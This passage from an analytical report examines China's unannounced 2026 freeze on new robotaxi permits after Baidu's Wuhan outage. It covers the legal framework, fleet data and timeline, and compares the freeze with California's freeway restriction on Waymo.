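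Even with these deadlines, a city could legally have left an application undecided for most of the freeze. If it had accepted an application on 15 April, it would have had to decide by mid-May under the ordinary limit, but under the joint procedure with the full extension it would have had until about mid-July, shortly before Bloomberg reported that permits were returning.

Local rules set shorter deadlines, which apply whether or not the permit is legally a licence. Shenzhen's draft allows 20 working days (Article 18). Chongqing's 2022 rules allow five working days for a first check of the papers and then 15 days for the joint review (Article 14). Chongqing also has a simpler procedure for adding cars of a model already in use (Article 21), so a long wait for a reply there would be harder to explain as ordinary processing.

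The Licensing Law would also have helped companies whose permits were about to expire. Under Article 50, a licence holder normally applies for renewal 30 days before expiry, and if the authority has not decided by the expiry date, the renewal counts as granted. It is unknown whether any city applied this rule to a robotaxi permit during the freeze.

### The suspension clauses

The rules for self-driving cars include powers to suspend or withdraw permission. Most apply to a particular company or vehicle after something has gone wrong, but a few are much broader.

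The city permits are based on document 97, a set of national rules. A second set, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, which the three ministries and the housing ministry issued in November 2023, covers a separate pilot. That pilot is for Level 3 and Level 4 models that are ready for mass production, as the law firm Han Kun explained in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (2023). Carmakers apply together with the organisations that will use the cars.

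| Clause | When it applies | Whom it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of document 97, Article 32(2) | Local authorities see a major safety risk | The test or service concerned | Authorities revoke the notice and take back the plates |
| Draft of document 97, Article 35 | A company fails to report a serious accident within 24 hours | That company | Authorities may suspend its activities for 24 months |
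| Shenzhen draft, Article 38 | A car goes out of control or has an accident | The company running it | The city may suspend the company while it assesses the case |
| Chongqing rules, Article 16 | Local police or transport officials have concerns about the road or the cars | The company running the tests | Officials may require changes or a pause |
| 2023 guidelines, Part 3, item 22 | Repeated offences or accidents, wide public impact, or a serious hazard | Pilot cars with the same model and version of the driving system | Users switch the system off until officials confirm a repair |
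| 2023 guidelines, Part 4, section 1(3) | National or provincial authorities see a safety risk in the pilot | Potentially any participant | Participation stops until officials confirm the corrections |

Two of these clauses could apply to a company that had no incident. Article 32(2) of the draft requires only that the authorities see a major safety risk, and Shenzhen's draft rules under the final document 97 keep this ground in their Article 32(3). The last clause in the table is broader because it doesn't require the risk to be major or to come from any particular company.

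But neither clause fits the freeze, because both stop activity already under way. Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running but reportedly could not get new permits. The 2023 guidelines also require a safety operator in the driver's seat (Part 3, item 9), so they don't cover taxis without one. Even if the guidelines had covered Apollo Go, item 22 would have halted cars with Baidu's software but not those with Pony AI's.

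The approval process gave officials enough discretion to hold up fleet growth without a suspension clause. Under Article 23 of Shenzhen's draft, a company that wants more cars of the same type must explain why it needs them, and the working group may set conditions such as a minimum test mileage. A city with similar rules could tell an applicant, without mentioning a freeze, that it had not shown a need for another 50 cars.

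### Could a refused applicant appeal or sue?

On paper, applicants can challenge a refusal or a failure to answer a licence application in time. Article 7 of the Licensing Law gives them the right to administrative reconsideration, in which another government body reviews the decision, and the right to sue. The Administrative Reconsideration Law covers both kinds of complaint (Article 11) and normally gives applicants 60 days to file (Article 20). Article 12 of the Administrative Litigation Law lets courts hear them too. For some complaints about official inaction, applicants must go through reconsideration before suing.

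A company could not sue over the freeze as a whole, because Article 13 of the Litigation Law excludes orders that apply generally. It would have to challenge one city's refusal or failure to respond. It could then ask the court to examine the document behind the refusal (Article 53), but there would be no such document if the instruction was oral. If the company won, the court would most likely order the city to decide the application, and the city could still reject it on other grounds.

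The company would also need proof that it had applied. Article 32 of the Licensing Law requires the authority to give a dated receipt when it accepts or rejects an application. If an official had phoned the company and asked it to wait a few months before applying, it would have no receipt and no decision to challenge.

No robotaxi company is known to have tried any of this. A lawsuit might have taken longer than the freeze, and the company would have been suing the officials whose approval it needed for more cars, more roads and paid rides.

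### The case for and against an unwritten freeze

The best argument for acting informally is speed. Other fleets might have had the same weakness as Baidu's, and an instruction to hold back permits could take effect within days. A formal order would have taken longer to draft, and officials would have had to define which vehicles and companies it covered before they understood the fault.

The freeze was also easy to reverse. Cities could start approving permits again one at a time because there was no order to repeal. Existing permits stayed valid, so officials did not have to compensate holders for their losses, as Article 8 of the Licensing Law requires when a valid licence is withdrawn in the public interest. Whether any official considered that cost is unknown.

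Companies had no text defining what the freeze covered, so a maker of driverless delivery vans could not look up whether it applied to them. The freeze had no end date, so a company hiring staff for a new city had to guess when it could start. Officials had also not stated what a company must do to get permits again, so a careful operator had no way to qualify for permits early.

A short public notice could have avoided most of these problems without much delay. It could have paused new Level 4 passenger permits for 60 days, exempted renewals, and listed an address for companies' objections. When permits began to return in July, WeRide told Bloomberg that it welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment".

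## Why did the freeze reach companies that had not failed?

No official appears to have explained why Pony AI and WeRide had to wait for permits after Baidu's cars stopped. The most likely reasons are that officials could not yet rule out the same fault in other fleets and that the cities had an inspection to finish. But regulators had reportedly halted approvals once before, when no company's technology had failed.

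### The pause of 2024–25

Bloomberg traced the earlier freeze, in late 2024, to protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs, and reporting from that year confirms that drivers were worried. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), a Bloomberg story from 1 August, opens with a couple on a motorcycle who swerved in front of a driverless cab and forced it to brake. Apollo Go had extended its service to nearly the whole city on 19 June, according to the automatic digest of a Caixin magazine article, *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?* (Zhai, 2025). According to the digest, Apollo Go had around 400 cars and about 1% of the market, in a city where some 29,400 ride-hailing cars worked on an average day. The digest attributes the dispute partly to Baidu's low fares, which is plausible, since 400 cars alone could not have taken much work from 29,400.

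The dates are uncertain. On 4 January 2025 Zhai cited an unnamed person in the industry who thought that a "policy cooling-off period" of nearly six months was more or less over. That would mean it began in July 2024, in the middle of the dispute and well before Bloomberg's "late 2024". Both accounts could be right if officials first slowed approvals and later stopped them. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) is consistent with a long pause. In July 2024 four companies received the city's first permits to carry passengers in driverless cars on a trial basis, and the next permits it lists date from July 2025. But the timeline mostly records firsts, so Shanghai may have issued routine permits in between.

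There is better evidence on how the pause ended. On 30 December 2024, Wuhan announced that the provincial legislature had approved the city's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, to take effect in March 2025. Beijing passed its own regulation the next day. Guangzhou's was awaiting provincial review, which people familiar with the matter expected in January or February, according to Caixin's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025). Zhai's source took these moves as the sign that the cooling-off period was over. The digest adds that IM Motors, a brand of the state-owned carmaker SAIC, announced a Level 4 road-test permit on 30 December. If so, at least one city was issuing permits slightly before Bloomberg's date of early 2025.

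Very little is known about the freeze's scope. Bloomberg did not say which cities or permit stages were affected or which agency was responsible, and a "policy cooling-off period" could just as well mean delayed regulations as withheld permits.

The car journalist Smy instead attributes the earlier suspension to a "similar stoppage in late 2024". Smy names no source for this, and the evidence favours the protests as the cause. If the cooling-off period began in July, a breakdown late in the year could not have started it. The digest of Zhai's article does mention an "incident" in Wuhan, but the only trouble it describes is the dispute over fares and jobs. Smy may have misread Bloomberg, which wrote that regulators had now paused permits at least twice because of a "Baidu-related incident"; the earlier incident was the protests.

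If Bloomberg is right that protests caused the 2024–25 pause, no company could have ended it by improving its cars. The protesters objected to robotaxis taking work from drivers, which applied to Pony AI's cars as much as to Baidu's. In that case, one company's trouble had already held up its competitors before 2026.

A milder case came in between. In December 2025 regulators approved only two of the nine carmakers that had submitted plans to sell cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, links the delay to a deadly crash that drew wide public attention. This is weaker evidence of a habit, because two companies won approval and the other seven may have had problems of their own.

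### Reasons for stopping everyone

Officials gave reasons only for the review, citing recent safety incidents and the aim of safe and orderly testing. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the outage had alarmed the authorities, who wanted to prevent similar incidents. The other explanations are interpretations by journalists and analysts, or inferences from how robotaxis work.

One possible reason is that competitors might have had the same weakness. Every robotaxi company relies on a data link like the one that apparently failed in Wuhan, and in April officials may not have known whether the fault was limited to Baidu's system. Another company, Waymo, had already had a mass stoppage during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Cars from its fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*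 (Gioino, 2026). In March the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that police and rescue workers were having to move the cars themselves.

This would explain a pause in new permits, but not why existing fleets stayed on the road. If Pony AI's cars were liable to stop all at once, the danger came from the cars it already had, and the freeze only kept that danger from growing. Officials may have thought a second mass stoppage was unlikely, or been unwilling to take taxis away from passengers in several cities because of a suspicion.

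Hu, writing for Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies for investors, argued that one broken robotaxi is a product problem, but a hundred stopped in traffic start to look like an infrastructure problem. An earlier accident in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, lends this some support. In December 2025, a self-driving vehicle run by the company Hello was involved in a crash that reportedly put two people in hospital. Hu mentions a temporary suspension of the local service but no national measure. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, yet the response was national. The number of cars that failed together seems to have mattered more to regulators than the harm done, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

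The cities also needed time to inspect, and the officials who had to correct their own schemes were largely the same ones who approve permits. Permits reportedly began to return only after the review had ended, which fits this explanation. On this account, companies such as Pony AI would have had to wait even if their technology were faultless, because the cities were checking their own supervision as well as the cars.

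Bloomberg also gave a political explanation, without attributing it to anyone. It wrote that Beijing was trying to balance safety concerns and public resentment over jobs lost to AI against its wish to build up domestic technology in a race with the United States. In July, in an article that The Star reprinted, Bloomberg interpreted the return of permits as a sign that the government was again putting advanced technology at the top of its priorities.

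The precedent of 2024 makes the part about jobs believable, but Bloomberg's account of the 2026 freeze describes only an outage, with no new protests by drivers. The evidence that officials cared about the global technology race is somewhat better. Hu cites a February 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, that treated autonomous driving as a strategic part of that competition. Concern about the race would be a reason to keep a pause short and leave existing fleets alone, but it can't explain why officials would start one.

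Hu also thought the pause could build public trust and help the industry in the longer term, even if it set the Chinese programme back by a year or more. But the freeze was unannounced, and a passenger in Shenzhen who never learned what failed in Wuhan, or what inspectors checked locally, has little reason to trust a robotaxi more than before.

### Tony Han's objection

Han Xu (Tony Han in English), WeRide's chief executive, wanted regulators to penalise only companies with poor safety records. In May he warned against blanket crackdowns and argued for safety rules modelled on aviation, according to the automatic digest of a Caixin article. He also expected the restrictions to be brief and the government's underlying support to continue.

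Han had an obvious interest in the matter, but the freeze did hurt his company. Hu reports that after news of the freeze, Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by 2.8%, WeRide's by 4.7% and Pony AI's by 5.5%. Bloomberg's figures from during the trading day showed Baidu falling furthest, so Hu's may be closing prices. On Hu's figures, shares in the two companies whose cars had kept running fell more than shares in Baidu, whose cars had stopped. Baidu has a large search and advertising business, while WeRide and Pony AI had yet to make a profit and needed bigger fleets to do so.

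Han has also said that self-driving cars will probably never be 100% safe, though he expects them to be ten times safer than human drivers within a decade. If he is right that they will never be completely safe, some company's cars will fail every few years. A regulator that stops the whole industry each time would keep interrupting even the best operators, and a company would gain less from being careful.

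The comparison with aviation supports Han less than it first appears to, because aviation regulators also ground planes belonging to airlines that have had no accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 planes of that model with the same kind of panel until they passed inspection. The order applied to United Airlines, which had had no such accident but flew planes with the same part, and did not apply to Airbus planes.

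These regulators also don't always wait until they know the cause. In March 2019 China's own aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 one day after the model's second fatal crash in less than five months, while investigators were still working on both. It announced the decision publicly and explained that both planes were newly delivered and had crashed in the take-off phase. So a regulator can issue a public order covering a defined group of machines before it knows why some of them failed.

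For robotaxis, the closest equivalent to an aircraft model is probably the driving system together with the platform that supports it. An aviation-style order after the Wuhan outage would have stopped Apollo Go's cars in every city where they used the same system, and left Pony AI and WeRide alone unless they shared the suspect part. China's 2023 pilot guidelines already included a rule of this kind for cars with the same driving system. The freeze instead held up new cars from every company and took no existing car off the road.

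The strength of Han's objection depends on what officials knew. If Baidu had shown them by mid-April that the fault lay in equipment only Baidu used, officials had little safety reason to hold up WeRide's permits for another two months or more. If they did not know where the fault lay, a short general pause was defensible. No cause has been published, so outsiders can't tell what officials knew.

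### California's order against Waymo

In November 2026 a US regulator responded to repeated robotaxi failures by restricting one company. The United States had no federal law on self-driving safety when Gioino wrote in May. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides that month, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. It then filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles with the federal road safety agency. The filing described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's DMV also imposed a restriction,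 and freeway rides resumed in late July.

The corrections did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

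The DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways from 11 November. The restriction applies to both its deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told the broadcaster KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, and that the highway patrol incident had contributed to the decision (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

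The DMV was less open about the order at first than these statements suggest. The order became public only on 17 November, six days after it took effect, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) says the DMV emailed its announcement the same day. But once the news was out, the agency confirmed the order, named the incidents and stated what Waymo had to do.

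To resume freeway service, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date. Meanwhile, Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it says it provides more than half a million trips a week, and can test on freeways with a trained person at the wheel. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 were largely isolated and caused no injuries or collisions.

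CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that Waymo then halted robotaxi rides on freeways across the United States. This went further than the order required, because it included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The order did not change other companies' permits.

The DMV had recently updated its rules for such cases. It announced the approval of new ones on 28 April 2026, the day before Bloomberg reported the Chinese freeze, with some taking effect at once and others later, according to CDLLife's *California’s new AV rules give police power to cite driverless vehicles*. The text on deployment permits, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, matches what happened to Waymo, though the news reports do not say which clause the agency used:

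- If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can restrict a company's permit immediately.
- It can limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car.
- The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must provide within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile.
- The company can submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction.

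### What each approach gains and loses

| | China's freeze | California's order |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Any that needed a new Level 4 permit | Waymo |
| What stopped | Larger fleets, new tests, new cities | Driverless cars on freeways |
| Public grounds | None | Repeated entry into construction zones |
| How a company gets out | Not stated | By showing that its cars handle the hazard |
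| How a company can object | On paper, by challenging a city's refusal or silence | Hearing within 21 days of a request |

California's approach removes a known danger quickly and gives Waymo a reason to fix it. Other operators also learn that they can lose access to the freeways if their cars do the same. But the DMV can act only after something has gone wrong. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May, the company made corrections, and workers on Route 101 faced the same danger in November. If another company's software has the same flaw, an order against Waymo doesn't fix it.

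The *Order to Adopt* partly makes up for this by requiring every company with Level 4 cars in deployment to report each quarter on cars that got stuck, or to report that none did. The DMV can use these reports to compare fleets without stopping any of them. The reports would not reveal a fault that has yet to occur, such as a first platform failure that stops a hundred cars.

A general pause can guard against a hidden fault like that, and officials can impose it without evidence against each company. But it delays good and bad operators alike. A company that applied for a permit in May had no advantage even if its cars would have pulled over safely on 31 March.

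The two cases are an imperfect comparison of national styles because the DMV could see what Waymo's cars had done wrong, whereas the Wuhan fault was hidden somewhere in Baidu's system. China also took a targeted measure by suspending one company's cars in Wuhan. This was harsher than California's order because it covered every road in the city. The freeze added protection against other fleets growing with the same flaw, which was valuable only if they had it. Officials could have partly checked this by having each company cut the data link to a few cars on a closed road and watching where they stopped.

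## Did existing fleets keep running, and did they stop growing?

Pony AI and WeRide appear to have kept their robotaxis on the road in China during the freeze, but Apollo Go's service stopped in several cities besides Wuhan. Pony AI and WeRide reported larger fleets in months when companies reportedly could not get permits for more cars. The larger fleets probably don't contradict the freeze, because Pony AI counts the cars it has built, whether or not they have permits.

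### The services that continued

Pony AI and WeRide avoided the question of new permits in their statements to Reuters on 29 April. On WeRide's earnings call of 13 May, a Bank of America analyst asked how the reported halt to approvals affected the company. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, replied that officials had "basically halted the new approvals for the added autonomous driving vehicles", according to the company's transcript (WeRide, 2026). He said that WeRide's existing cars were still operating and its orders were increasing. He called the halt a short-term adjustment and said that central and local officials had assured him of their continued support in talks.

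This is the best public confirmation of the freeze, because Han was speaking on the record to investors and his company had been in contact with the officials concerned. He also said he had seen the reports, so he may partly have been repeating Bloomberg, but he had a good opportunity to deny the story if it was false.

Pony AI's chief executive, James Peng, was vaguer when an analyst from the bank Jefferies asked him on 26 May about regulation in China and abroad. Peng replied that current policy discussions and updates had no direct impact on the business, and pointed out that he had just raised the company's targets for the year, according to the transcript, *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He did not say whether Pony AI could still get permits for new cars.

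Pony AI's order figures support its claim that the service was running normally. Average weekly paid orders from 27 April to 24 May were 119% higher than in January, according to *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). Nearly all of that period came after Bloomberg's report. Robotaxi revenue rose from $8.6 million in the first quarter to $12.1 million in the second, according to *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). Part of that increase came from supplying cars to partners, so revenue is weaker evidence than orders.

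Pony AI also used the May call to distance itself from the Wuhan outage, without naming Baidu. Its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said the public would not accept a car that "simply stops dead on a high-speed road" to wait for rescue. He said Pony AI's cars could drive normally without a network connection and would find a safe place to pull over if a component failed. No regulator appears to have published a test of these claims.

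### Apollo Go outside Wuhan

The freeze reportedly left existing permits alone, but 王 wrote in June that Apollo Go had suspended service for corrections in several places besides Wuhan. Hu reported that users in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, were lamenting the service's disappearance. Apollo Go was reportedly carrying out safety drills and inspecting its vehicles there, and planned to return gradually afterward.

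Passengers in Guangdong told Wang that they had seen a few Apollo Go test cars in Dongguan and Shenzhen at the end of May. More photographs appeared on social media in June. The returning cars had large new areas of blue-green paint, and a card inside showed passengers where to find the emergency handle and the escape hammer.

The evidence varies a good deal from city to city:

| City | Company | Reported state of service | Strength of evidence |
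|---|---|---|---|
| Dongguan | Apollo Go | Stopped, with test cars back from late May | Fair: Hu, and passengers who spoke to 王 |
| Shenzhen | Apollo Go | Test cars seen in late May, normal service by late June | Good for the return, weak for the stop |
| Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu | Apollo Go | Normal service restored by late June | Weak: 王 only |
| Nanjing, Hefei, Jiaxing | Apollo Go | No service in late June | Weak: 王 only |
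| Ezhou | Apollo Go | No service in late June, though empty cars were reportedly still driving in one town | Weak: 王 only |
| Beijing, Shanghai | Pony AI | Running normally on 29 April | Fair: company statement |
| Shenzhen | Pony AI | Running throughout, with more stops at transport hubs | Good: company results |
| Guangzhou | Pony AI, WeRide | Running, with larger service areas | Good: company results |

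For seven of these cities, the only known information about Apollo Go comes from an article by 王. The newspaper 21st Century Business Herald carried it on a platform for self-publishing writers, with a disclaimer that it did not represent the paper's views. 王 seems to have compiled the list partly from Apollo Go's app, which is unreliable because it still listed Wuhan as open. One user waited for a car that was due within a minute according to the app, then learned from customer service that bad weather had stopped the service across the city.

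The article's dates are also unreliable. 王 wrote that nearly two months had passed since the outage, but the article appeared 87 days after it, so some of the observations may be several weeks older than the publication date.

There is better evidence that Apollo Go was back in Shenzhen. According to 虎嗅, Baidu reported that its driverless orders there rose by about 170% from the second quarter to the third. Baidu had expanded its coverage area and added pick-up points, but if the service was down for part of the spring, some of the increase was only a recovery. Baidu has not disclosed how many cars it runs in Shenzhen.

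No authority appears to have published an order stopping Apollo Go in these other cities. Local officials may have asked it to stop during the review, or Baidu may have withdrawn the cars itself because they depended on the same platform as the Wuhan cars. Either way, Apollo Go fared worse than its competitors in several cities.

### The fleet figures

The companies report their fleets on different dates, and WeRide does not always separate China from the rest of the world:

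| Date | Pony AI, worldwide | WeRide, worldwide | WeRide, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About 1,000 | – | – |
| Late March 2026 | About 1,450 | – | About 800 |
| End of April | – | About 1,300 | About 1,000 |
| 24 May | 1,776 | – | – |
| 30 June | 1,975 | – | – |
| 31 July | – | Over 1,800 | – |
| 30 September | 2,768 | – | – |

Most of these figures come from the companies' own results and calls. The late March figures are less reliable because they come from an automatic digest of a Caixin article, which gives increases of roughly 250 cars for Pony AI and 200 for WeRide. Pony AI's figure for the end of 2025 is rounded and comes from 李's *Robotaxi收入暴增691%！小马智行Q2营收同增69%，经营杠杆撬动亏损大幅收窄*. WeRide's July figure comes from 虎嗅 and must cover only robotaxis, because WeRide's whole Level 4 fleet, including vans and buses, had already reached about 2,800 in April.

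Pony AI's fleet grew by 199 cars between 24 May and 30 June, dates well inside the reported freeze. That is about 160 cars a month, the same as the average rate 李 calculated for the first half of the year. On these figures, the freeze did not slow Pony AI's fleet growth.

WeRide's growth in April is harder to interpret, because most of the 200 cars it added in China could have received permits before the freeze started.

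### How a fleet can grow without new permits

Pony AI announced in May that its fleet had passed 1,700 cars. It said in a footnote that it had "produced" 1,776 robotaxis by 24 May, so the count would include any car that had left the factory but had no number plates. The footnote to the June figure gives only the date, but Pony AI's chief financial officer, Leo Wang, also said approximately 2,000 vehicles had been "produced" when he presented the June results, according to *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

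Pony AI wrote in those results that all of its seventh-generation robotaxis, including the Toyota, BAIC and GAC models, were in daily service, which seems to contradict this. But it probably meant that every model was in use, not every car, because Peng said on the call only that three models were in daily service.

Some of the extra cars may also have been outside China. By May, Pony AI had services open to the public in Croatia, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea, and was starting driverless deployment in Dubai. Its product revenue grew in the second quarter mainly because it delivered more robotaxis to partners, who pay for the cars under its "joint deployment" model. The partners include foreign companies and the Chinese ride-hailing company OnTime. Pony AI has not said how many of its cars are abroad.

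Pony AI announced more than 4,000 cars for foreign markets in August, but these do not explain the increase because most had not yet been delivered. Peng described them as secured commitments, while the written results listed them as "under agreements in negotiation".

Cars abroad cannot explain WeRide's growth in April either, since the increase from about 800 to 1,000 was in China alone. Earlier approvals are a more likely explanation. On the same call, Han reported the larger fleet and said that approvals for additional cars had stopped. Both statements can be true if the cars had received approval before the halt or if WeRide, too, counts cars waiting for permits. WeRide did not define "fleet" on the call.

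Earlier approvals are a weaker explanation for the cars Pony AI added in June. If other cities' permits list each vehicle individually, as Nanjing's test notice does, a company could hardly have obtained approval in March for cars it had not yet started to build, though it could have put cars built in the winter into service in the spring.

Enforcement may also have been uneven. Pony AI obtained a permit for demonstration operation in Guangzhou in April 2026, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It then expanded from the outlying Nansha and Panyu districts into central Haizhu by late May, and into Tianhe and Huangpu by August. If Guangzhou granted the permit after the meeting of 14 April, officials there were still approving at least some applications when the freeze may already have begun. But the filing gives only the month, so the permit could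 equally have come before the meeting.

It is also unclear how the expansion was allowed under the freeze, because additional roads normally need approval too, and Bloomberg's sources did not mention them. Guangzhou may have approved the additional districts as part of the April permit, or it may have kept approving roads because the freeze did not cover them.

Han's description of the halt matches the part of Bloomberg's report that mattered most to fleet growth. Han also had more reason than Peng to be precise, because the analyst had asked him about the halt directly. Peng's remark that policy updates had no direct impact would fit a narrower freeze than Bloomberg reported, but he was talking to investors a month after the share price fell, and may have meant only that existing cars were running and that he expected new permits soon.

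Counting cars at production can explain Pony AI's figures even if every city observed the freeze. It also weakens Caixin's conclusion that companies had added hundreds of driverless cars to their "operations" despite the pause. The companies had certainly added cars to their fleets, but nobody outside the companies and the city governments knows how many were carrying passengers.

Order numbers don't show how many cars Pony AI had in service in May. Suppose all of its roughly 1,000 cars were in service in January. If only the 1,450 or so cars built by late March were in service in May, each would have needed about 50% more paid orders per week to produce the reported growth of 119%. That is a large increase, but it is plausible because Pony AI had moved into central Guangzhou, where demand is higher. If all 1,776 cars were in service, each would have needed only about 23% more, which is also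 plausible.

Measuring the freeze directly would require counts of cars with valid permits in each city at the end of March, June and September, broken down by company and permit stage. If the counts in Guangzhou and Shenzhen stayed flat from April to July, that would show that the freeze held there while factories kept building cars. An increase in only one of the two cities would suggest uneven enforcement. Shanghai's published yearly totals are too coarse to show a three-month stop.

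### Slower entry into new cities

The freeze is easier to see in Pony AI's plans for new cities than in its fleet figures. The company had been preparing in Changsha and Hangzhou in April, and in August Peng told investors that both were still among the cities it planned to enter that year. Nearly all the progress it reported between April and August was in cities where it already operated or in foreign markets. In November it announced that it had begun deployment in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, an island district of Zhuhai. The announcement did not list Changsha.

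This is consistent with companies being unable to enter new cities until permits returned, but it does not prove it. Opening a city takes months of mapping, testing and hiring even with a permit, and Pony AI had not published a date for either launch. Still, a delay in launching is more informative than the fleet total, because Pony AI needs the city's approval to start carrying passengers in Hangzhou but not to build more cars.

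虎嗅 cites Caixin as reporting that several robotaxi companies expanded more slowly after regulators ordered the review. This seems to conflict with the Caixin article about growing fleets, but both can be true if companies kept building cars while they waited to get permits and enter new cities. Fleets might also have grown faster without the freeze. Pony AI added 793 cars from July to September, the quarter when permits reportedly began to return. That is about 264 a month, well above its earlier rate. But it had already been buying inventory for a larger expansion in the second half of the year, so its growth might have sped up anyway.

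Baidu does not publish figures showing how Apollo Go's fleet has changed over time. Apollo Go completed 3.2 million orders in the first quarter, according to Caixin's digest, and its weekly peak in March exceeded 350,000. The number of cities it reported serving rose from 26 at the end of 2025 to 30 in October 2026, but the count includes foreign cities, so it is weak evidence about Chinese permits. In November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that Apollo Go would concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and get more use out of its cars. This may be a response to the events of the spring, but it would also be sensible for a company trying to make robotaxis profitable.

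### Share prices and targets

WeRide's share price after the falls of 29 April is a poor measure of the freeze's effect because the company was buying back its own shares, which tends to support the price. Its board had approved purchases of up to $100 million on 23 March, before the outage, and WeRide had spent about $61.4 million by 12 May.

None of the published fleet targets fell. In November 2025 Pony AI planned to reach 3,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025). Pony AI raised its target to more than 3,500 on 26 May, about four weeks after news of the freeze. WeRide kept its target of 2,600 robotaxis worldwide.

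Wang attributed Pony AI's higher target to strong orders, growing interest from partners, and cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen that now covered their own running costs. He did not mention permits. Pony AI counts cars when they are produced, so it could in principle reach 3,500 without any new Chinese permits. The higher target is therefore weak evidence about what regulators were allowing.

The company's capital expenditure rose from $12.5 million in the first quarter to $32.2 million in the second, mainly to build seventh-generation robotaxis and pay for data centres and servers. This is stronger evidence, because managers would hardly have spent so much on cars during the freeze if they had expected it to last for years. Foreign partners could have taken some of the cars, but Peng told investors in August that the domestic market would remain a significant part of the expansion.

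WeRide's managers put more emphasis on business abroad. When a UBS analyst asked about tighter scrutiny of permits in China, the chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, replied that some foreign markets offered a clearer and faster path to attractive returns in the near to medium term. She cited higher prices and favourable regulation, but said China remained a key long-term market. WeRide had been expanding abroad since 2021, and the freeze strengthened the case for that strategy.

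Insurers do not seem to have concluded from the Wuhan outage that all robotaxis were riskier. When Pony AI renewed its policies, it paid 19% less to insure each seventh-generation car than a year earlier. The company said this premium was about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver.

At the end of September, Pony AI needed 732 more cars to reach 3,500, or about 244 a month through December, slightly fewer than it had been adding. In November it restated its target as 3,500, having earlier said "more than 3,500".

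## How long did the freeze last, and how did it end?

The freeze lasted roughly three months, from April 2026 to late June or July. No authority published a start or end date, so these come from news reports and company announcements. Apollo Go's suspension in Wuhan lasted longer. Passengers could order rides again in parts of the city from early August, but in November local officials still described the return of commercial service as being in the future.

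| Date in 2026 | New permits nationwide | Apollo Go in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | – | Service stops across the city |
| 2 April | – | Transport bureau promises to publish findings |
| 14 April | Three ministries order the review | – |
| 29 April | Bloomberg reports the freeze | Investigation reportedly continuing |
| 13 May | WeRide's chief executive confirms a halt to approvals | – |
| 29 May | Ro expects the pause to last until the end of June | – |
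| Late June | Review reportedly finished | – |
| Early July | – | Residents film cars on the road again |
| 21 July | News of Momenta's test permit in Shenzhen | – |
| 23–24 July | News that some cities are issuing permits again | – |
| 3 August | – | News of rides in three districts |
| 26 October | News of XPeng's permit in Guangzhou | – |
| November | Pony AI announces deployment in three more places | Officials describe road tests in one district |
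| 1 December | News of Pony AI's test permits in Changsha | – |

Many of these are dates of publication, and the events behind them may have happened days or weeks earlier.

### Counting the days

The freeze lasted roughly 83 days, measured from 29 April, when Bloomberg reported it, to 21 July, when Internet Info Agency reported Momenta's permit. If it began with the ministries' meeting on 14 April, it lasted roughly 98 days. Neither figure is exact, because both the start and the end could have come earlier.

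The freeze started no later than 29 April, because it was already in force when Bloomberg's sources described it. It probably started no earlier than 1 April, because the outage happened on the evening of 31 March and Bloomberg's sources later dated the suspension to April. On 7 April, iChongqing's *China’s Robotaxi Sector Advances Commercialization as Key Players Hit New Milestones* (2026) still described an industry on the rise, with new licences helping Changan, XPeng and Pony AI move from testing to large-scale operation. Those licences may well predate the outage, so the article is only slight evidence that the freeze had not yet begun.

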